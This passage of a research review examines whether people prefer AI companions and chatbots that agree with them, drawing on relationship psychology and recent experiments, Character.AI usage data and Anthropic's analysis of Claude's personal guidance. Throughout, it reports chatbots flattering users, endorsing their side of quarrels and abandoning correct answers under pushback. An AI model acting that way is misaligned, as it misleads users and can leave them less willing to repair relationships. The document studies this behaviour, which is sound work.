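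Affirming a person's ideal may mean withholding approval of what they are doing now. Suppose the woman has told her AI companion that she wants to stop dropping people as soon as they disappoint her. If it encourages her to block Maya, it supports what she wants tonight but works against the change she wants to make in herself. It might instead ask what she would write to Maya if she had already broken the habit. That question challenges her, but by her own standard rather than anyone else's. If her ideal were to stop putting up with bad treatment, affirming it might mean encouraging her to block Maya.

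In four studies, Drigotas and colleagues found a strong association between feeling that a partner affirms one's ideal self and moving closer to that ideal. Affirmation was also associated with better-functioning and more stable relationships. *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (Drigotas, 2002) reports a similar association between affirmation and people's own well-being.

These associations could partly reflect errors of memory, since someone pleased with her progress may give her partner too much credit for it. Rusbult and colleagues partly addressed this problem. In the first of their four studies, they asked the members of 187 newly committed couples to list the six most important parts of their ideal selves, which ranged from finishing a master's degree to becoming less selfish. Participants rated their own progress, but the researchers also filmed each couple discussing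 one goal from each partner and had trained coders rate how both partners behaved. Other studies in the set used friends' reports and followed people over time. One was an experiment, but it varied how closely a new acquaintance resembled the participant's ideal, not how a long-term partner behaved. It is reasonable to think affirmation helps people change, but the evidence that it causes the change is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

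### When criticism brings change

Partners also tell each other plainly what they want changed. Overall and colleagues (2009), in *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships*, filmed 61 couples who were trying to change something about each other, then collected ratings of the change every three months for a year. They classified people's behavior as positive or negative in tone and as direct or indirect. Being direct meant stating the problem and the change wanted, while being indirect could mean using hints, charm or sulking.

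Immediately after the discussion, people thought the direct approaches had been relatively unsuccessful. But over the following year, both positive and negative direct approaches predicted more change, according to the partners who were supposed to change. Positive, indirect approaches seemed successful at the time but predicted no later change.

Ratings collected straight after these conversations therefore poorly predicted what the conversations would achieve. A developer who relies on users' immediate reactions could easily be misled in the same way. But Overall and colleagues didn't assign anyone to be direct, so other differences between the couples may explain the result. For example, people who are direct once may raise the subject again every week, and the repetition may be what changes their partner. Even if directness did cause the change, the change may not have been good for the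 partner.

Other studies found that trying to change a partner can do harm. Orina, Wood and Simpson (2002), in *Styles of influence in close relationships*, studied dating couples' discussions and found that couples compromised less when people insulted or punished their partners, but tended to move towards each other when people appealed to the relationship. Overall and Fletcher (2010) surveyed 202 people and followed 155 over six months. Those who felt their partner was trying to change them were more likely to conclude that they fell short of what the partner wanted. In *Improving intimate relationships* (2011), a study of 160 people, those who focused on changing their partner reported harsher methods, less success and a lower opinion of the relationship.

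Even constructive attempts to influence a partner may do little for the relationship. *The roles of self-regulation and partner regulation on romantic relationship quality*, a study of 114 Australian couples, found that such attempts were unrelated to relationship quality for either partner, while people's efforts to manage their own behaviour benefited both.

*Behavioral variability reduces the harmful longitudinal effects of partners' negative-direct behavior* (Overall, 2020) also links harsh directness to worsening problems, but less so when partners' behaviour varies. Together, these studies give some support to telling people clearly what is wrong, but much less to doing it constantly or with contempt. They also suggest that criticism from a partner hurts so much because the person criticised may take it as a sign that their partner regrets choosing them.

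### What carries over to an AI companion

Reis, Collins and Berscheid (2000) describe influence as the hallmark of interaction, meaning that each partner's behaviour affects what the other does next. A conversation with a chatbot fits this description. But unlike a human partner, an AI companion can't leave the user, has no needs, puts little effort into each reply and has no independent stake in how the user's life turns out. The predictions that follow are inferences from research on people, not findings about AI.

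If dating people prefer praise because they fear losing their partner, self-verification should be stronger with an AI companion, which users can't lose by making a bad impression, though a company can still close or alter it. Users might seek self-verification from the first evening, as spouses do, and those with low self-views might seek agreement with those views sooner than they would from a new friend. The difference should be greatest for people with low self-esteem. *The influence of individual and partner self-esteem on relationship satisfaction* notes that they are more sensitive to signs of rejection.

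However, if spouses want to be known mainly because they have to run a household together, that motive should be weaker with AI. If a man is bad with money, a wife who overrates him might hand him the household accounts, whereas a chatbot wouldn't. Researchers could test this by letting the same people choose feedback about themselves from an AI companion and from a new acquaintance.

Criticism from an AI companion should also hurt less. Overall and Fletcher's participants took their partners' attempts to change them as a sign that they fell short of their partners' ideals, and an AI system has no ideal partner to compare the user with. The woman might accept "You do sometimes cut people off" more calmly from a chatbot than from a boyfriend. This advantage could shrink if the developer designed the companion to play an easily disappointed lover.

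But an AI companion without needs also has fewer reasons to give when it asks someone to change. People often ask their partners to change because it would make their own lives better. A man who misses his wife at weekends can ask her to work less for the sake of the marriage, and Orina and colleagues' results suggest that such appeals are persuasive. A chatbot without needs can't honestly make the same appeal, so its criticism is probably easier to hear but also easier to ignore.

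The user gets attention without having to look after anyone in return. If satisfaction depends more on feeling known than on knowing the other person, she may find this one-sided arrangement more satisfying than it sounds, though it would not necessarily make her better off.

Effort is evidence of care. When Ruth stays on the phone until two in the morning, she gives up sleep, and the woman can tell that she matters to Ruth. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying at that hour. Users who think about this should find it easier to believe that an AI companion understands them than that it cares. But many may not think about it, and *The impact of emojis on perceived responsiveness and relationship satisfaction* notes that perceived responsiveness can have effects even when actual responsiveness is low. Researchers could test whether users perceive more understanding than care by scoring understanding,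 validation and care separately instead of averaging them.

Ruth also has a stake in the outcome. If she advises blocking Maya and it goes badly, she will hear about it for months and may have to choose sides at the next birthday party, so she has a reason to think before she agrees. An AI companion faces no such consequences, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the woman is right, unless its developer has trained it to consider her longer-term interests. But it isn't jealous of Maya and has no ideals of its own to press on the woman. She might reasonably treat its criticism as more impartial than a friend's, although the company behind it usually has an interest in her coming back.

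*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what happens when an AI system presents people with a version of themselves closer to their ideals. In the study, 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each account in the first person, using a therapy method that replaces harsh interpretations with more constructive ones. For example, "I failed" might become "I am learning". Participants rated their own text and then the new one.

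On five-point scales, participants rated the rewritten accounts 0.61 higher than the originals for fitting the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 lower for fitting the person they currently were and 1.93 lower for feeling like their own text. Negative feelings fell by 0.61 on average. The rewriting helped most people feel better, but it made the accounts less recognisable to many of them as their own. Users may therefore welcome a system that affirms their ideals and still feel that it has misdescribed them.

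The study had no comparison group, and people would probably feel less ownership of any text someone else had rewritten. It also lasted only one session of about an hour and used a tool for rewriting text rather than a companion. The model had to infer people's goals from one short account, whereas a spouse has had years to learn them.

Participants' comments show where the rewriting went wrong. One objected to a sentence that had them commit to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel confident enough to say it out loud. Another, whose visa status prevented visits home, dismissed a suggestion about staying connected with family as "empty talk". A third complained that the model had smoothed over "all the jagged parts" of the story, and a fourth said the positivity was "making my dark side seem even darker".

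Others liked the new version. One felt it affirmed a way of thinking that would help them become the person they wanted to be, and another could imagine growing into the leadership role it described. Rusbult and colleagues suggest that a partner who resembles someone's actual self may be better at spotting realistic obstacles to their ideals, and several of the complaints were about obstacles the model had missed or played down. An AI companion could start by acknowledging such obstacles. It might tell the woman, "You want to stop cutting people off, and tonight you're too angry to feel like trying," and then ask what she would like to say to Maya tomorrow.

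## What people choose when they can compare agreeing and challenging AI

Research on couples and friends suggests what people might want from an AI companion, and several teams have recently tested this directly. They set up chatbots to agree, argue or stay neutral, and recorded which ones people trusted, enjoyed or chose. People favored the agreeing chatbots in most of these comparisons. When they didn't, the reason was usually what the researchers had compared agreement with.

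### Choosing one of three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to an ordinary choice. In the last of its five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice about and discussed it with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to agree with the user's views and support them. The neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. After three exchanges with each, people picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

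Just over half of people (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got 25.0% and 20.4%, but not which got which. So at least a fifth of people wanted to continue with a chatbot that had just argued with them. Neither the topic nor the order in which people met the chatbots detectably affected their choice.

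When people explained their choice, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were much more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Many participants therefore seem to have been choosing a listener rather than an adviser, which fits the finding that people's satisfaction with a relationship depends heavily on feeling known.

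But the neutral chatbot may have failed to acknowledge people's feelings, which it could have done without taking a side. Because language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so, the researchers had GPT-4o write each neutral reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating or affirming language. That pass might have removed a sentence such as "Most people would be hurt by that", although it only acknowledges a feeling. Some people may therefore have chosen the sycophantic chatbot because it acknowledged that they were upset, rather than because it took their side. To test this, the researchers would have needed a fourth chatbot that acknowledged feelings without taking a side.

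### Ratings after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how a chatbot's agreement affects people's quarrels as well as their opinions of the chatbot. Their three experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the strangers had blamed the person asking, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants didn't know the strangers' verdict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

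The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, named source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
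| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined quarrels, people rated the endorsing reply higher in quality, even though a crowd of strangers would have thought it wrong. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

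All the effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. The live chat is still the better guide to real use, and an advantage of half a point on a seven-point scale is modest. The reported percentages also imply that people who had spent eight turns with a disapproving chatbot rated their likelihood of returning between 4.5 and 5 out of 7, so although they liked it less, most had not ruled out using it again.

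The second experiment labelled each reply as written by a person or by an AI, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity, and were more likely to want to return. The label did not detectably change how far endorsement shifted participants' views of who was right, so people can evidently be wary of an AI adviser and still be swayed by its endorsement.

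Cheng and colleagues' participants also often mistook agreement for impartiality, frequently describing the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants who chose the challenging chatbot tended to see it as the objective one. The difference may be that they had used all three chatbots, whereas each of Cheng and colleagues' participants had used only one. Most users rarely put the same problem to several chatbots, so when a chatbot agrees with them about a friend, they have no second opinion on the screen to compare it with.

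These experiments can't show whether people liked endorsement or disliked disapproval, because they didn't include a neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies but found that people often read them as implicit agreement.

### Comparisons with a default model

Outside a laboratory, people mostly use default models, which have no added instructions about agreeing or disagreeing, and these already agree a good deal. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all ones where readers had blamed the poster, and on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. On more than 3,000 general advice requests, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The endorsing chatbot in the live-chat experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so its advantage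 over the disapproving chatbot is roughly that of an ordinary chatbot over an unusually stern one.

Braden Hall and William Hart added a default model to the comparison. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that plays along"), describes their experiment, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular default model. People who had the validating chatbot felt more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who had the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking more fully.

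People liked and enjoyed the default model about as much as the validating one, and put in about as little effort. These results give only the direction of the effects, so they don't show how much enjoyment people gave up for the extra thinking. But they do suggest that someone who talks to a popular chatbot about a boyfriend is already getting something close to the validating version.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain tested whether making a model more sycophantic than its default wins it more approval. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. One was the default model. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument, while staying respectful. A "soft" sycophantic version looked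 for reasons why the user might be right and raised concerns very gently, and a "hard" sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy. Each person discussed three policy questions with their assigned version: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

The versions behaved very differently on standard tests.

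| Test | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user in questions about social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Took both sides when each party to a conflict told their story | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Still gave the correct answer after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

People's ratings differed mainly between the objective version and the others, rather than following the same gradual slope. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than each of the others for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default model. Naveed and Fain found no significant differences between the default model and either sycophantic version, even though the hard version gave up nearly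 all its correct answers under pressure on the separate factual test.

That last finding is less certain than it looks. Each version had only about 50 people, so the estimates were uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point either way, and the study could easily have missed a small increase in satisfaction from extra sycophancy. The default model also scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a more sycophantic version to score higher. The evidence that people were less satisfied with the objective version is stronger, though they still gave it 3.76, well above the middle of the scale.

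The low respect ratings are odd because the chatbot was instructed to be respectful. People may have taken disagreement itself as a sign of disrespect. The objective version may also have been curt, since the researchers changed its manner as well as how much it agreed. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the default model, which may have led some to rate it lower.

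A second experiment by Naveed and Fain helps check whether people learn more from a chatbot that challenges them. In it, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft version about 7. But an AI grader that didn't know which version people had used found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Hall and Hart's participants also wrote more when a chatbot challenged them, and felt that they had learned more. That feeling doesn't establish that they had, and writing a complaint about headphones may be too easy a task to test whether people learn more.

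### Agreement and warmth

Chatbots that agree with people often sound warm too, so if an experiment changes both together, we can't tell which one people liked. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026), Sun and Wang varied them separately. Their 224 American participants discussed driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o that opened with a balanced overview and asked what they thought. For half the participants, the chatbot then took their side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while for the other half it kept presenting both. In each half, some chatbots praised the user warmly and others kept a plain, professional tone.

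Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Chatbot moved to the user's side | Chatbot kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Plain | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the plain chatbot seem more authentic but made the one that complimented them seem less so. One man who used the plain, agreeing version decided that its programming wasn't the reason it agreed with him: "I think I was making good points". People whose agreeing chatbot also praised them were more suspicious, and 26 of them said so in their comments. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

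Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust in a plain chatbot and lowers it in a complimentary one, but this applies only to the part of trust that depends on seeming authentic. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which tended to raise their trust in the chatbot's competence, so its overall effect could still be positive in the complimentary chatbot. People also saw little difference in tone between the two, rating the complimentary version 4.97 out of 7 for being warm and complimentary and the plain one 4.81. So small a difference seems unlikely to reliably reverse the effect of agreement, and the statistical evidence that it did was not strong.

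One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments gives the idea limited support. They wrote endorsing and disapproving replies in both a warm, human-like style and a machine-like one. Endorsement increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm, though this result barely reached statistical significance. Style did not detectably affect quality ratings or whether people wanted to return. Perhaps people can suspect an adviser of flattery and still want to use it again.

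The same experiment suggests that delivering disagreement kindly is not enough to make users welcome it. Warmth did not noticeably narrow the gap between disapproval and endorsement, in either quality or likelihood of returning. Some of Sun and Wang's participants enjoyed friendly disagreement, and one liked that the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". But they were discussing driverless cars, and a balanced view on that topic isn't a judgement on the person who disagrees.

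Warmth has a strong appeal of its own. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot speaks like a devoted friend, saying that it cares, is proud of the student, and has "got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it is kind but plainer, mentioning that AI doesn't have feelings and talking about what students in general experience. Both chatbots encourage the student to speak to the group.

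Of the 253 adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the friend-like one, 13.8% preferred the plainer one and 19.4% liked both equally. Most of the others wanted to talk to neither. A smaller share of parents, 53.4%, preferred the friend-like chatbot for their child. The adolescents also felt emotionally closer to the friend-like chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64).

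Kim and colleagues intended the two conversations to differ in style but not substance, and report that adolescents found them similarly helpful. The second claim is doubtful, because the friend-like chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the other 3.88. That gap is wider than the one for trust, although only the trust gap was statistically significant. The substance also differed a little. The plainer chatbot pointed out that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the friend-like one never offered an excuse for the classmates. Still, the study mainly tests warmth, and it shows how large a preference warmth can produce when the advice is nearly the same. In any experiment that compares a warm, agreeing chatbot with a cool, disagreeing one, some of the preference for warmth will be mistaken for a preference for agreement.

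### Reward for agreement or penalty for challenge

Side by side, the experiments conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

| Experiment | What people compared | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Personal problems | Most people chose the sycophantic chatbot |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing and disapproving | Quarrels | Endorsement earned higher ratings |
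| Hall and Hart, described by Lee | Validating, challenging and default | Relationship problems | Default and validating did about equally well, and better than challenging |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default and two degrees of sycophancy | Policy questions | Only the objective version lost approval |
| Sun and Wang | Agreeing and balanced, with and without compliments | Driverless cars | Agreement seemed authentic without compliments but not with them |

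In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 273 people picked the sycophantic chatbot as their first choice. The neutral and challenging chatbots got 125 and 102, not necessarily in that order. At best, the neutral chatbot beat the challenging one by 23 people. If people only disliked being challenged, it should have done about as well as the sycophantic one. People therefore seem to reward agreement, unless the neutral chatbot lost because the editing made it cold.

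People may also penalise chatbots that challenge them. Counting first choices doesn't distinguish people who found the challenging chatbot unbearable from people who ranked it a close second. Naveed and Fain's respect ratings are better evidence of a penalty, since people rated the objective version much lower than the other three, which did equally well.

All the findings except Sun and Wang's would fit a pattern in which approval rises as a chatbot moves from arguing to staying neutral to agreeing about as often as default models do, then changes little with further agreement. Researchers would then find that people clearly prefer a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or stern one, but not to a default model. But this pattern is pieced together from findings on different models, topics and measures. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary agreement in several steps within one experiment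 and keep the tone constant.

Sun and Wang's results may differ because of the topic. A person who is told he is right about driverless cars gains very little, and he can easily think of objections the chatbot has skipped. When the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling is told she is right to be angry, the reply also assures her that she has behaved well, and because the chatbot has only her account, nothing in the conversation contradicts it. The results may also differ because Sun and Wang's chatbot began with a balanced view and then abandoned it, so participants could see its position change. Users can't see such a change when a chatbot agrees from its first message. Both explanations are reasonable, but none of these studies tested both kinds of topic or compared early agreement with late agreement.

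### The missing test of self-views

People might prefer agreement because they want to see themselves favorably (self-enhancement) or because they want their existing view of themselves confirmed (self-verification). To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the preference is weaker, or reversed, among people who already thought poorly of themselves.

None of these experiments reports testing whether people's views of themselves affect which AI they prefer. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They checked whether personality, demographics or attitudes to AI changed how much people preferred the endorsing chatbot, and found that none did. But a personality score doesn't show how someone thinks others see her. Someone who scores high on agreeableness may believe that she is good company or that people tire of her. Naveed and Fain asked about experience with AI, and Sun and Wang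 asked about that as well as attitudes to AI and interest in driverless cars. Lee's description of Hall and Hart's experiment mentions no measure of self-views.

Researchers have usually measured how people see themselves to find out whether a chatbot might change it. In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the average person at the start and end, to see whether agreement would inflate their self-ratings. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint on a similar question. Neither study shows whether people who started with a low opinion of themselves wanted a different kind of chatbot.

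Kim and colleagues' survey of adolescents offers only a weak hint that unhappy young people want praise rather than confirmation of their troubles. Those who preferred the friend-like chatbot were more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plainer one. But anxiety isn't a self-view, and depressive symptoms, which are more closely tied to negative self-views, made no significant difference. The chatbot also praised an invented student, and self-verification theory doesn't predict how people react to praise for somebody else.

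The way researchers define sycophancy tends to obscure self-verification, the preference for feedback that confirms one's view of oneself. Cheng and colleagues count "You did what's right for you" as a sycophantic reply to "I think I did something wrong", because it affirms the user while contradicting what the user said. This is sensible if the danger is flattery. But the same measure would count a chatbot as non-sycophantic if it told a self-critical user that she had behaved badly, as usual, even if she had been blameless. When people who believe they are generally at fault describe a quarrel, an endorsing reply contradicts their self-view and a disapproving one confirms it. If self-verification affects how people choose chatbots, the advantage of endorsement should shrink among these people. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this by giving participants a short questionnaire about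 their self-view a few days before the conversation.

People who want to be seen as they see themselves and people who want praise would both naturally say that the sycophantic chatbot "understood me best." The remark sounds like the first motive, self-verification, because in the experiment with couples and invented graphs, accuracy made people feel understood and flattery alone did not. But most people have positive self-views, so a chatbot's praise also seems accurate to them.

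In an experiment to separate the motives, researchers would first measure how participants see themselves on a few specific qualities, such as whether they are good company, and how sure they are. They would do this at least several days before the conversations, so that the questions didn't influence them. They would then recruit equal numbers of people with clearly positive and clearly negative views of the same quality. Each person would describe a relevant recent event and talk to two unlabelled chatbots. Both chatbots would be warm, acknowledge the person's feelings and refer to the same details of the story, but one would draw a favourable conclusion about the quality and the other an unfavourable one. For example, the first might tell the woman who thinks people tire of her that she had kept inviting Maya and clearly made an effort. The second might say that, from her description,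 she could be hard work for her friends.

If people with negative self-views chose the favourable chatbot by a smaller margin than other people did, that would be evidence of self-verification. It would show that they prefer criticism only if most of them chose the unfavourable chatbot. Adding a third chatbot that runs an ordinary default model would show whether the systems people use every day are more like the favourable chatbot or the unfavourable one.

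Research teams that have recruited samples of 500 and 2,405 could probably recruit enough people for this study. If 80% of people with positive self-views and 60% of those with negative ones would choose the favourable chatbot, about 80 people in each group would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Based on Kwang and Swann's estimate of how common positive self-views are, filling both groups would mean screening roughly 270 members of the public. If the true figures were 75% and 65%, the researchers would need about 330 people in each group and would have to screen around 1,100. The ethical problem is harder, because the study would expose people who think badly of themselves to a chatbot that agrees with them. The researchers would have to keep to mild, specific faults, exclude anyone in serious distress and explain the deception promptly afterwards.

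Researchers should also ask participants to choose more than once, since Swann's hurried participants chose differently from those with time to think. In the new experiment, they could ask for a rating as soon as the first reply appears, ask participants to choose between the two chatbots after a pause, and a week later have them pick one of the two to open for a conversation about something else.

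## What records of real use show

People in the experiments talked for a few minutes to chatbots that researchers had set up to agree or argue. Ordinary users choose a system themselves, use it for whatever they like and stop when they want. Surveys, chat logs and public complaints record some of this behaviour, often over months or years, but it is harder to tell from them whether people were drawn to a system because it agreed with them.

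### Who uses companions, and for what

Some of the most detailed data come from Character.AI, where users create many of the characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the service for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories for an extra $20 each, which came to 4,664 sessions.

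When people had to choose companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity as their main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship. But when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The donated chats fit the second figure better, with people seeking emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play appearing in 68.0%. Many people who say they use chatbots for fun evidently get company from them too.

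The shares from the chat logs are probably too high for users in general. Donors chose which conversations to hand over, and people who had tried Character.AI once and disliked it couldn't join the study. One language model summarised each session and another sorted the summaries, so a single tender scene in a long adventure story may have been enough for a session to count as companion-like. Two of the published figures also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report at least one companion-like conversation for 92.9% of all donors, but for only 47.8% of donors who hadn't named companionship as their main use. About 133 people in the whole survey had named it, which is too few to explain the difference.

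Being single and having few people to confide in were only weakly related to using chatbots mainly for companionship. Most of the sample (59.5%) had a romantic partner, and single people were slightly less likely than the rest to name companionship as their main use. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name it, but a difference of one standard deviation in network size changed the likelihood by only about three percentage points. Non-binary users were about 18 points more likely to name companionship, although there were fewer than 60 of them. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being, but either could contribute to the other.

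None of this shows how often the characters agreed with users. A character could disagree gently but often while giving emotional support, or never disagree in a romance.

### Hostile characters

Zhang and colleagues also found "risky and dark" role-play, meaning illicit or taboo scenarios, in 30.7% of the donated sessions. Some users role-play with characters who are stalkers, interrogators or unfaithful partners, which seems to conflict with the idea that people want a companion that takes their side.

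In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit by theme. Of these, 1,254 (5.6%) were about acting out violent or abusive scenes, which the researchers interpret as a way for users to feel powerful. More than twice as many, 2,997, were about having romances, friendships or families with characters. These counts measure what people discuss on a forum, so they are a poor guide to how popular hostile characters are on the service.

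The posts are more useful for showing who controls the conversation. Users can write a character's personality in advance, and if they dislike a reply, they can swipe to get a different one, edit it or delete it. One user wanted a hostile character, but the model kept drifting back to kindness, and the user complained of having to post a summary every four messages to remind it that the character wasn't supposed to be nice. Another was annoyed that a chatbot made characters openly declare their attraction, when the original characters would probably have said something else or shown it another way. A third, in an interrogation scene, produced a DNA test that proved their innocence and was exasperated when the interrogator stayed suspicious.

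These users wanted characters to behave as the story required, and a villain who sneers because the user asked him to is following her instructions. An AI companion that advises the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling not to block Maya's number is questioning a decision about her own life. If a villain threatens a heroine she has invented, none of her beliefs are challenged, and she can make the heroine win. In one exchange that Ma and colleagues describe, a character looms over the user and tells her she isn't very intimidating, and she turns his blood into dishwashing liquid. Hostile characters are therefore evidence against the idea that people want only kindness from AI, but they are little evidence against the idea that people prefer agreement.

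Users don't fully control what the character says, though. One user set up a scene in which a partner who had cheated would try to make amends, but the character said the user hadn't been enough. The user cried, and attributed the reaction to low self-esteem. The reply may have matched a negative self-view, but the user wasn't seeking to confirm it, because they had asked for an apology.

Records of which replies users swipe away would be better evidence than forum posts. Researchers could compare how often users discard insults aimed at an invented persona with how often they discard insults aimed at a fault they have described as their own. If the two rates were equal, users' taste for scripted hostility would look much more like a real wish to be challenged.

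### Advice, and what happens when users push back

Requests for advice are easier to interpret than role-play, where it is often unclear whether a reply concerns the user's real life. Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, analyzed such requests in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these requests, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money.

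An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships came up much more often, and the published shares imply that they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations.

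Two kinds of sycophancy stood out in the relationship chats. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request. If Claude told the woman that Maya plainly didn't care about her, it would be making the first mistake.

The 9% is far below Cheng and colleagues' 51%, but the 51% came only from posts where other readers had blamed the writer. Claude's users brought all kinds of questions, including many where it would have been reasonable to agree with them. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade another, and people checked only a small subset of the grades. The differences between topics are therefore more trustworthy than the overall rate.

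Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suggests that because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, pushback combined with a one-sided account makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

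This is one of the few signs in real conversations that users actively move a model towards agreement, but it is only a correlation. People may push back most in long, heated conversations where Claude would have been more sycophantic anyway. Pushing back can also be sensible. If Claude advises the woman to give Maya another chance and she replies that Maya has been mocking her in front of others, that new fact should change the advice.

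A lack of pushback is equally hard to interpret. Almost four in five relationship conversations contained none, which might mean that users accepted what Claude told them, or that it had already told them what they hoped to hear. A persuaded user and a fed-up one may also both close the window, and their transcripts would look the same.

Anthropic invented relationship conversations based on the ways people pushed back, and trained newer models on them. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. The test was demanding because the new model had to continue real conversations that had already gone wrong. In one, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described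 anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic changed many other things between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. It also gives no figures on whether users liked the franker model any less, which would have been the most useful evidence of how much they want agreement.

### What users say about affirmation

Long-term users of AI companions tend to talk more about being known than about being praised. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One called theirs "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist, because they held less back with it and could talk to it for hours. Another said their companion understood them because of what they had taught it about themselves, and could sometimes predict why they were anxious. A third liked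 that theirs noticed when they had missed something.

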